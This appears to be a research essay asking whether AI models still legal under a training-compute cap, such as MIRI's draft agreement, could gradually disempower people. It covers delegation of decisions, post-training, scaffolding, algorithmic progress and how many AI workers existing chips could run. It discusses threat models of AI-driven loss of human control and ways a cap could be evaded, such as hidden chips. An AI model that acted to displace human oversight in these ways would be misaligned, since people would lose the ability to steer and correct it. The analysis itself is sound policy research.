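# Could AI Models Allowed Under a Training Cap Already Drive Gradual Human Disempowerment?

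## The question and the argument behind it

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. A training cap is a legal limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a new AI model. Some proposed international AI agreements include such a cap, which would keep developers from building much stronger systems but leave existing ones in use.

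Suppose governments cap AI training and the cap holds, so nobody trains a model larger than it allows. Today's models would stay on sale, and companies would keep using them to handle customer complaints and work on software. Public agencies would use them to sort benefit applications, and media firms would use them to write articles and choose what each reader sees. The question is whether the permitted models (those that predate the cap and new ones that stay below it) could take over enough of this work to gradually erode human influence, even if nothing stronger is ever built. If they could, a cap might prevent a sudden takeover without preventing this gradual loss of influence.

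### The argument of Kulveit and co-authors

The idea of a slow route got its best-known statement from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their scenario needs no AI that deceives its makers or grabs power. AI systems could follow instructions faithfully and people could still lose control, because competition rewards whoever hands over more. The argument consists of six claims, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from a careers-advice nonprofit, restates in plain words:

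1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems at present serve human interests, roughly.
2. Several things keep them that way, among them voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on advanced AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this would pull the systems further from human interests.
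5. When one system drifts, others become more likely to drift too, as when economic power buys political influence.
6. People could therefore lose their influence step by step, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the reliance on human labour, which is also the easiest part to overlook. Unlike voting, which people set up on purpose as a control, the economy's need for workers is a safeguard that nobody designed. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Firms have to pay people to grow, ship, roast and serve it, and those workers spend their pay on things they want, including coffee, so money keeps going towards human wants without anyone planning it. Without the workers, the beans might still reach the café, but nobody would earn wages from the work, and producers would turn to whoever still had money to spend.

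Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Households therefore steer most production by what they buy. The paper puts the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, at about 60%.

Newer labour-share figures are lower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts workers' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income. These measures differ from the one behind the 60%, so the gap does not show a fall of seven or ten points. The record low is also weak evidence about AI. GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947,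 but noted that the share has been falling for decades and listed weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

The same reasoning applies to governments. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in a January 2026 interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed free and educated people to make their countries rich. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Culture has been restrained in a similar way, because groups whose customs left them unable to support or reproduce themselves tended to disappear. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. If machines do the productive work, harmful customs no longer reduce a society's output, and that restraint weakens.

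People would let this happen because they benefit from it at first. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm brings in AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its rivals copy it. None of these early adopters feels any loss of power. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price drops, or officials find that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. Duvenaud goes further and expects that people will come to see human involvement in important work as irresponsible, so that a hospital putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem like one letting a child do it.

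The surgeon example depends on AI that is better than the surgeon, but it is not entirely clear how strong the AI has to be for the argument to work. Kulveit and colleagues hold that even incremental improvements can undermine human influence. The interview starts from AI at or above human level, although Duvenaud adds that disempowerment is already happening "in a few small ways". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios in general assume uninterrupted technical progress. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that speeds disempowerment but leave out the resistance and conflict that would slow it. A training cap would be resistance of this kind. The argument therefore can't simply be applied to a world with a cap, since its proponents were mostly picturing a world without one.

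### What counts as disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow much richer, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, however wealthy the economy is.

Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment, the comfortable kind, to come earlier and thinks it could last a long time. Nearly every service would get cheaper and better. Real hardship would begin only after the machine economy had doubled so many times that people had to compete with machines for scarce land or energy. An economy running on permitted models would presumably be a long way from that point, so relative disempowerment is the more pressing worry under a cap. It is also harder to notice, because nobody's living standard has to fall. Duvenaud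 compares people in this position to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the wealth that industry created.

People disagree about who would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still earn income from the capital they own, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. It concludes that if AI does what its owners want, power would be concentrated among a few people. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend. For most people the difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a clerk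 whose work no longer gives her any leverage has lost it whether it went to a machine or to the machine's owner. The remedies differ, however, because taxes and competition law can be applied to an owner.

It also matters whether disempowerment is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a looser category, "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, which may leave them feeling disempowered or weaken their own thinking. A society could meet that description and recover within a few years. Applying the stricter standard therefore requires knowing both how many decisions AI makes and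 whether people can still take them back.

### Four words for what happens to a job

A training cap limits training compute, the computing used to make a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and a cap sets the maximum number of FLOP that may be used to train any new model. Running a finished model also takes computing, called inference compute, which a training cap does not by itself limit.

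Once a model is in use, four terms describe its effect on work: exposure, augmentation, automation and delegation. People often treat them as interchangeable, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI and jobs. An insurance claims handler, for example, reads each claim, checks it against the policy, asks for missing documents, estimates the damage, looks for signs of fraud, decides what to pay and explains the decision to the customer.

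Exposure is the share of tasks, hours or wages in a job or economy that researchers judge AI technically able to affect or perform. If a model could do the work that fills 28 of the handler's 40 hours a week (an invented figure), the job's exposure is 70%. The figure would be the same at an insurer that had never bought any AI. It also depends heavily on whether researchers count all the hours AI could speed up or only the smaller number it could take over entirely.

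Augmentation means AI helps a person who still does the work. For example, a claims handler opens a file, corrects the AI's summary and draft letter, and decides the claim. She may get through twelve files a day instead of eight.

With automation, AI completes a piece of work without a person doing it. Suppose an insurer writes a rule to pay any windscreen claim under £400 if the policy is current and the photograph shows a crack. An AI model then reads the form, checks the photograph and sends the money. People still made the choice when they wrote the rule, and they can read the rule and change it.

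When people delegate work to AI, they also hand over the choices made in doing it and no longer decide case by case. For example, an insurer might tell a model to settle household claims fairly and keep costs down. The model then decides how much proof to require, whose account to doubt and what sum to offer, while managers look at monthly totals. When a customer loses, there may be no written rule that explains why.

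These categories blur in practice. A handler who has to approve three hundred recommendations a day is formally a person with an AI assistant, but she can't be deciding much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives another reason not to treat augmentation as harmless. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work fits human values less well than what people alone would have produced, human influence could erode even while people still hold every job.

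Delegation is not always a loss, either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could increase their effective control by handing decisions to a competent AI that shares their aims, because human decision-makers are so selfish and error-prone. In the insurance case, a lot depends on whether the firm still employs anyone who could run the claims desk without the model.

### From a permitted model to a loss of influence

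Whether permitted models could disempower people depends on what the cap permits, what the permitted models can do, how much of that work institutions hand over to them, and whether handing over that much is enough to make people lose their influence.

A large effect at one step of the argument can be much smaller by the last step. Suppose, for illustration, that permitted models could do 60% of a country's office work, measured in hours, that institutions hand over half of this, and that a third of the work they hand over involves real choices. AI then makes the choices in 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 of office work, or 10%. Quoting the 60% as a measure of disempowerment would overstate it by a factor of six.

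But hours are a poor measure of influence. The choices in that tenth might concern stationery orders, or they might determine who gets a mortgage and which news stories millions of people see. The 60% could also rise under a cap, because developers can keep improving a permitted model with extra training for particular jobs and better software around it. Researchers can use exposure estimates and tests on real work to judge what the models can do, and adoption data to judge what institutions hand over to them. Whether the handover is enough to disempower people is mostly a matter of argument, and it is the most disputed question.

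A narrower version of the dispute appears in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant expects that if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as engineers adapted the technology to robots. He or she also thinks current AI is general enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour. Another participant is very sceptical of the growth claim. People could enjoy such growth without losing any influence, but the same disagreement about how much AI could change without becoming more intelligent applies to disempowerment.

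One answer is that permitted models are already good enough, and that institutions will hand over the work and decisions that human influence depends on as time passes, because copies are cheap and institutions compete. The opposite answer is that disempowerment requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and that permitted models will leave so much work only people can do that people will remain necessary and keep their bargaining power.

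## What a training cap forbids and what it leaves in use

The most detailed draft of a training cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI so much better at thinking than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would have no end date, and they expect the halt might last for decades. Institutions could spend that time handing work over to whatever models remained legal.

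### The rules on training

Article IV prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare the run in advance and show the code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can pause the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

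Post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run, has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count any training, however general, of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a company could give its best existing model nearly 10^24 FLOP of extra training. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft leaves open whether the compute from several runs on the same model would be added together.

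| Computing used | Main training of a new model | Further training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Declaration, approval and monitoring | Declaration, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

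A cap on computing would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It is less clear whether the restrictions cover scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. The commentary on the article includes advances in the algorithms that run a finished model among the restricted research, but the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change the model itself, such as better prompts.

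The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as industrial automation, as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. The technical body may also authorise training runs above the cap for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles. These exemptions make sense if the danger is superintelligence, but they allow some of the AI development most likely to replace drivers and factory workers.

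### How low the cap is

Developers already train models with far more computing than the cap would allow. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Under the agreement, nobody could train either model again from scratch, and a single post-training run on DeepSeek-R1 could use at most 2.5% as much computing as its original training. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

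A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" above 10^26. Those laws impose extra duties on developers, whereas MIRI's cap is a prohibition.

MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing it takes to create a dangerous model. It would rather limit abilities directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. The cap therefore limits FLOP, which developers can count in advance. MIRI also allowed for better algorithms, which will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time an agreement takes effect than it is now.

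Enforcement depends on controlling the chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and move it into a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

According to MIRI, 16 of these chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft rates one H100 at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit precision, which is about twice as fast, but only half of the chip's top speed, so the effective rate is still about 989 trillion. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second and reach 10^24 in 63 million seconds, or 731 days. They would reach 10^22 in just over a week.

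By the same arithmetic, about 390 hidden H100s, worth some $12 million at the 2025 price, could reach the cap in a month, so enforcement depends heavily on finding the chips. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Another reader of the post argued that if someone could train a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP (about 27 hours on a single H100), no government could realistically enforce a cap low enough to stop it.

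### Why existing models stay in use

None of these rules limits running a finished model. MIRI's companion post says that people may continue to use models created before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. No article of the draft explicitly grants this permission, but it follows from Article IV, which regulates only training. The commentary confirms it, noting legitimate reasons to keep using AI chips for existing services such as ChatGPT.

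A training cap leaves existing models in use partly for practical reasons. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had put many of these online for anyone to download, and governments can't recall files that people have already copied. Governments can only stop people from making large changes to these models.

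That does not explain why ChatGPT should stay, since its owner could switch off the computers it runs on. The drafters allowed it because they judged that existing models are useful and not yet dangerous in the way they fear, and because they wanted to avoid the more invasive monitoring that limits on use would require. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use fairly easily, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Slow cables between the chips can therefore prevent training while leaving people free to use the model. It is much harder to find out what people are using a model for.

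MIRI's agreement limits the training of new AI models but leaves existing ones in use. Some of the arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents also reduced existing weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them. The START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

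### The level a freeze would lock in

The strongest legal AI would therefore be the strongest model that exists on the day the agreement takes effect. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and a freeze today would leave all three in use. The rule depends on when a developer made a model, regardless of how much computing went into it. A model that a company had finished but not yet released would also stay legal.

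Each month without an agreement raises this level. MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect one or two years after the post, and developers have no reason to pause in the meantime. They might even speed up, because if governments announced a starting date, a company would gain by finishing its largest training run just before it, and the draft has no earlier cut-off date to prevent this. The cap on new models would stay at 10^24 FLOP unless the coalition changed it, so for years after a late start, the most capable legal models would probably be those trained before the agreement took effect.

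The case for leaving existing models alone also weakens the longer an agreement is delayed. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control use as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have these abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement negotiated now might need limits on use that the 2025 draft left out. Those limits would presumably apply to weapons and AI research, though, and not to a model that settles insurance claims.

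Two provisions in the draft could still restrain ordinary use indirectly. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the chips have to be off. The coalition may also limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, which would eventually limit how many copies of a model people could run at once. The power-off rule is meant to prevent forbidden training, and the production limit is meant to keep a country from stockpiling chips and then racing to superintelligence after it leaves the agreement. Neither is based on what work the models do or whom they replace.

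MIRI says its main concern is to prevent anyone from ever training a superintelligence. It adds that someone worried about job loss might want limits low enough to prevent anyone from ever training a model more capable than existing ones, since even small improvements could have a big effect. Scher and colleagues also list mass unemployment among the problems a halt would help address. A halt could plausibly protect jobs that only future models could do, but even a complete ban on training would not help someone whose employer can already replace her with Claude Fable 5.2.

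MIRI also has a different kind of disempowerment in mind than Kulveit and colleagues do. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the harms of AI that remains a tool, although they expect those harms to include economic upheaval and government oppression. They fear permanent disempowerment from systems that are no longer passive tools. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people can lose their influence even if AI always follows instructions. If that scenario is right, and existing models are strong enough to bring it about, MIRI's agreement could work as intended and still not prevent it.

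### Proposals that would limit use as well

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also chose 10^24 FLOP, but would have governments ban possessing and using systems above that level as well as developing them, with no exception for older systems. Anyone who used a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. Governments would review the limits at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to come down as algorithms improved. The treaty would make it illegal to run DeepSeek-R1 and the dozens of other models that Scher and colleagues counted.

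Such a ban would have been easier to introduce at the time. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy recommendations with the same cap on development, described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, which had been public for only about a year. Governments would now have to take much larger models away from businesses and public agencies that rely on them, and deal with copies that people have already downloaded. Unlike MIRI's agreement, though, Miotti's treaty would reduce the level of AI that institutions can hand work to.

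The restraints under discussion in the United States in late 2026 are milder, and most apply to future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Neither step withdraws a model that customers already have. Amodei wants laws that would slow the frontier down, but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

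Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would go beyond voluntary delays, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, as the strongest. It would let a federal testing body limit how fast AI companies' models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. Computing is one of the main inputs, so regulators could presumably use this authority to impose a training cap. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. By the time any cap began, another 18 months of new models would already be in use.

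The SAFE AI Act would also affect how models are used. Government evaluators would test a model before a company deployed it, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which might make them more careful about letting models act unsupervised. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would limit how much work an employer gives to a model that has passed its tests.

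Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government stop the use of a model as well as its release. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could do this only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Gradual disempowerment would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, an insurer that hands its claims decisions to a model over ten years doesn't create an imminent threat at any point.

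## How permitted models can become more useful and more numerous

A training cap would limit the size of new training runs, but people could still get more work out of the models they already have. An insurer could train a permitted model further on its old claims, build better software around it or let it spend longer on each file. Developers could teach small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and better training methods could make new models below the cap more capable. Anyone with enough chips could also run more copies. MIRI's agreement would restrict the search for better training methods but leave most of these other activities unrestricted.

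### Training on a job's own records

To post-train a model for claims work, an insurer would collect old claim files and the decisions that experienced handlers made on them. The model predicts each decision, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the handlers'. Where success is easy to score, as with code that either runs or doesn't, developers can also use reinforcement learning. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts.

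Training a model on a company's records takes little computing by the agreement's standards. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to generate one token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training on a token takes about three times as much. A million old claims of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, so one pass through them would take between 1.5 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 at which the agreement starts to require permission. Reinforcement learning takes more computing, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from, and a large programme might well need approval.

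The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would mostly prevent general upgrades. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be trained further with only 0.1% of that computing.

The gain from post-training is harder to estimate. MIRI lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses of FLOP limits and cites *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and similar techniques. For each technique, the paper estimated how much extra training compute would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results came from older models and particular benchmarks, so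 the gains may differ for a current model working at a claims desk. They still suggest that a cap on the main training run leaves out a good deal of what makes a model useful.

### Better software around the model

Scaffolding is software built around a model that leaves the model itself unchanged. At an insurer, it might be a program that opens a claim, has the model list the missing documents, emails the customer and calls the model again when the reply arrives. The program keeps notes because the model doesn't remember the claim between calls. It can also have a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's work. Testers tried a worker-and-critic setup like this on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects.

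Small improvements in accuracy add up when a job has many steps. Suppose an insurance claim takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the result, the model completes 36% of claims correctly (0.95^20). If a checking step catches and repairs half of the mistakes, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the share of correct claims rises to 60%. The insurer can then use the model for much more work, even though the model itself is no more capable.

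The agreement would probably not stop people from improving scaffolding, since its definition of frontier methods excludes changes that don't alter the model itself. A ban would be very hard to enforce anyway, because scaffolding is ordinary software that a programmer can write on a laptop.

Scaffolding increases the computing each job takes. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Agents, which are models that act over many steps, used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Much of the agents' total was text they were rereading.

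### More computing for each task

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to work through a problem at length before answering. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that users can make these models more accurate on many tasks, particularly in coding, mathematics and science, by spending more on running them.

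Another way to use more computing is to have the model make several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, using five times the computing. But someone or something has to recognise the correct answer. Programmers can test code, but there is no similar test for whether a settlement for a flooded kitchen is fair. The attempts may also share a mistake. Extra computing therefore probably helps less with judgement calls than with work that is easy to check.

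The agreement does not limit how long a model may run on a problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, treats this as a possible weakness of training limits. If running a model for longer made it dangerous, governments might have to monitor its use as well as its training, although the heaviest use might be feasible only on large clusters that they would already be monitoring.

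### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, developers have a strong model (the teacher) answer many questions, then train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the answers. The student needs fewer calculations per token, so the same chips can run more copies of it.

A new student would count as a new model under the agreement, but it could be small enough to need no permission. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each of a model's internal numbers, or parameters, so a student with 10 billion parameters that learned from 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If GPT-5 were the teacher, generating those tokens would take another 10^22 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would bring the project above the threshold for a declaration. Whether the project must be declared therefore depends on whether inspectors count the teacher's work as training. MIRI accepts that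 there are still ambiguities in how to count FLOP.

Developers combine distillation with better algorithms and cheaper chips, so it is difficult to tell how much of the savings comes from distillation. A student model rarely becomes much better than its teacher at what it was taught. Under a cap, distillation would mainly make existing abilities cheaper to use, which matters more for the number of AI workers than for the kinds of work they can do.

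### What better algorithms would do to the cap

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so developers can make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable without exceeding the cap. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year, a 10^24 FLOP run *t* years from now would be equivalent to a run of 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP today. MIRI cites research that puts *r* at about three. At that rate, a run at the cap would match DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months, when 3^*t* = 4, and a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today after two years.

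Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2× to 6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median of 16× and forecast about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×. Barnett puts the range of existing estimates at 3× to 60×.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until a run at the cap matches DeepSeek-R1 | What a run at the cap is worth after two years, in today's FLOP |
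|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 24 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3× | MIRI, post on FLOP thresholds | 15 months | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 9 months | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 16× | MIRI, median in the post on catch-up progress | 6 months | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 60× | Barnett, high end | 4 months | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The highest rates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that an earlier model had. This is presumably easier than creating a new ability, because developers know it is possible and can often learn from the earlier model's outputs. A commenter on the full post on LessWrong thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was reasonable, if slightly high, but too high as an estimate of what algorithms alone contributed.

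Even the lower rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured yearly capability gains among models trained with about the same compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of 0.4.

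The cap might also slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save proportionally more as training runs get bigger, so part of the gain came from larger runs rather than new inventions. That part would stop if runs had to stay at 10^24 FLOP. The evidence relies on extrapolation and ends before reasoning models appeared, but it is a good reason not to assume that the table's faster rates would continue through a decade of capped training.

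The agreement would also try to stop algorithmic progress directly. According to MIRI, the list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP would probably include only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If that worked, new models trained at the cap would be no more capable than those that could have been trained at the cap when the agreement began.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret project that recruited them might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. Illicit research could also make small, unmonitored training runs more capable. A run of 10^22 FLOP would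 match DeepSeek-R1 after about five and a half years if training efficiency tripled each year, or just over two years if it grew 16-fold each year.

New models would raise the level of legal AI only once they overtook the best old ones, so matching DeepSeek-R1 would not be enough. If the best old model took 10^26 FLOP to train, models at the cap would catch up in about four years if training efficiency tripled each year, or in 20 months if it grew 16-fold each year. If the research limits held, models at the cap might never catch up, and most improvements in the AI available to institutions would come from post-training, scaffolding and longer running times.

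### How many AI workers the chips could run

A company that has one good AI claims handler can copy it for as long as it has chips to run the copies on. Researchers estimate the possible number of AI workers by dividing the tokens that chips produce by the tokens it takes to do an hour of human work:

workers at any moment = chips × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 ÷ tokens per human-equivalent hour

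Epoch AI did a calculation of this kind for OpenAI in 2025. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 tokens a second per chip. To convert tokens into hours of human work, it used tests by METR, a nonprofit that compares AI agents with people on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

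With 300,000 tokens, a figure inside that range, the formula gives 2.6 million workers at any moment. Chips can run all day while people work about eight hours, so this equals nearly 8 million human workers. Epoch AI's own estimate, which combines two methods, was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The weakest assumption is the number of tokens in a human-equivalent hour. Epoch AI's other method used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, and estimated 80 million workers. At a million tokens an hour, the same chips would provide only 2.4 million. The number also depends on the job, because GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. The conversion makes sense only for tasks the model can finish. Epoch AI warned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because people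 can do many things that the model can't do with any number of tokens.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives a lower estimate for the whole world of 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. One of its three methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI services, so it measures how much AI work people were buying, which can be much less than the chips could supply.

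*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the special high-speed memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents at once for the strongest models, including 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. Running day and night, those 30 to 170 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

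Most of those chips don't exist yet. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If memory shipments grew as fast, 2027 would account for 64% of the three-year total, and chips shipped by the end of 2026 could run roughly 11 to 60 million of the strongest agents. This adjustment is crude and assumes that every chip runs agents. Still, chips that already exist could probably supply as many hours of work as tens of millions of full-time workers, at least in the kinds of work that agents can do.

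### Whether a cap would free chips

Chips that train models can also run them. *Counting AGIs* quotes a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that developers could run millions of copies of a model with the resources used to train it. A cap that ended large training runs would give owners of these expensive chips a strong reason to find other uses for them.

Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models and the rest to training and experiments. If the agreement led OpenAI to use all of its computing to run models, it could run about 2.3 times as many copies. This is an upper limit, because the agreement would still allow smaller training runs and some research.

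The worldwide gain would be smaller if other chip owners already use most of their chips to run models. According to Epoch AI's research overview *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If all three divided their computing as OpenAI did, ending their training completely would free 11 to 17% of the world total. Ending training at Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would free additional computing.

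Training chips would also be freed only once, whereas capacity has been growing every year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Even if the freed chips increased capacity 2.3-fold, that would equal only about six months of growth at the 4.6-fold annual rate. Over a long halt, new chips would therefore matter much more than the chips that training left idle.

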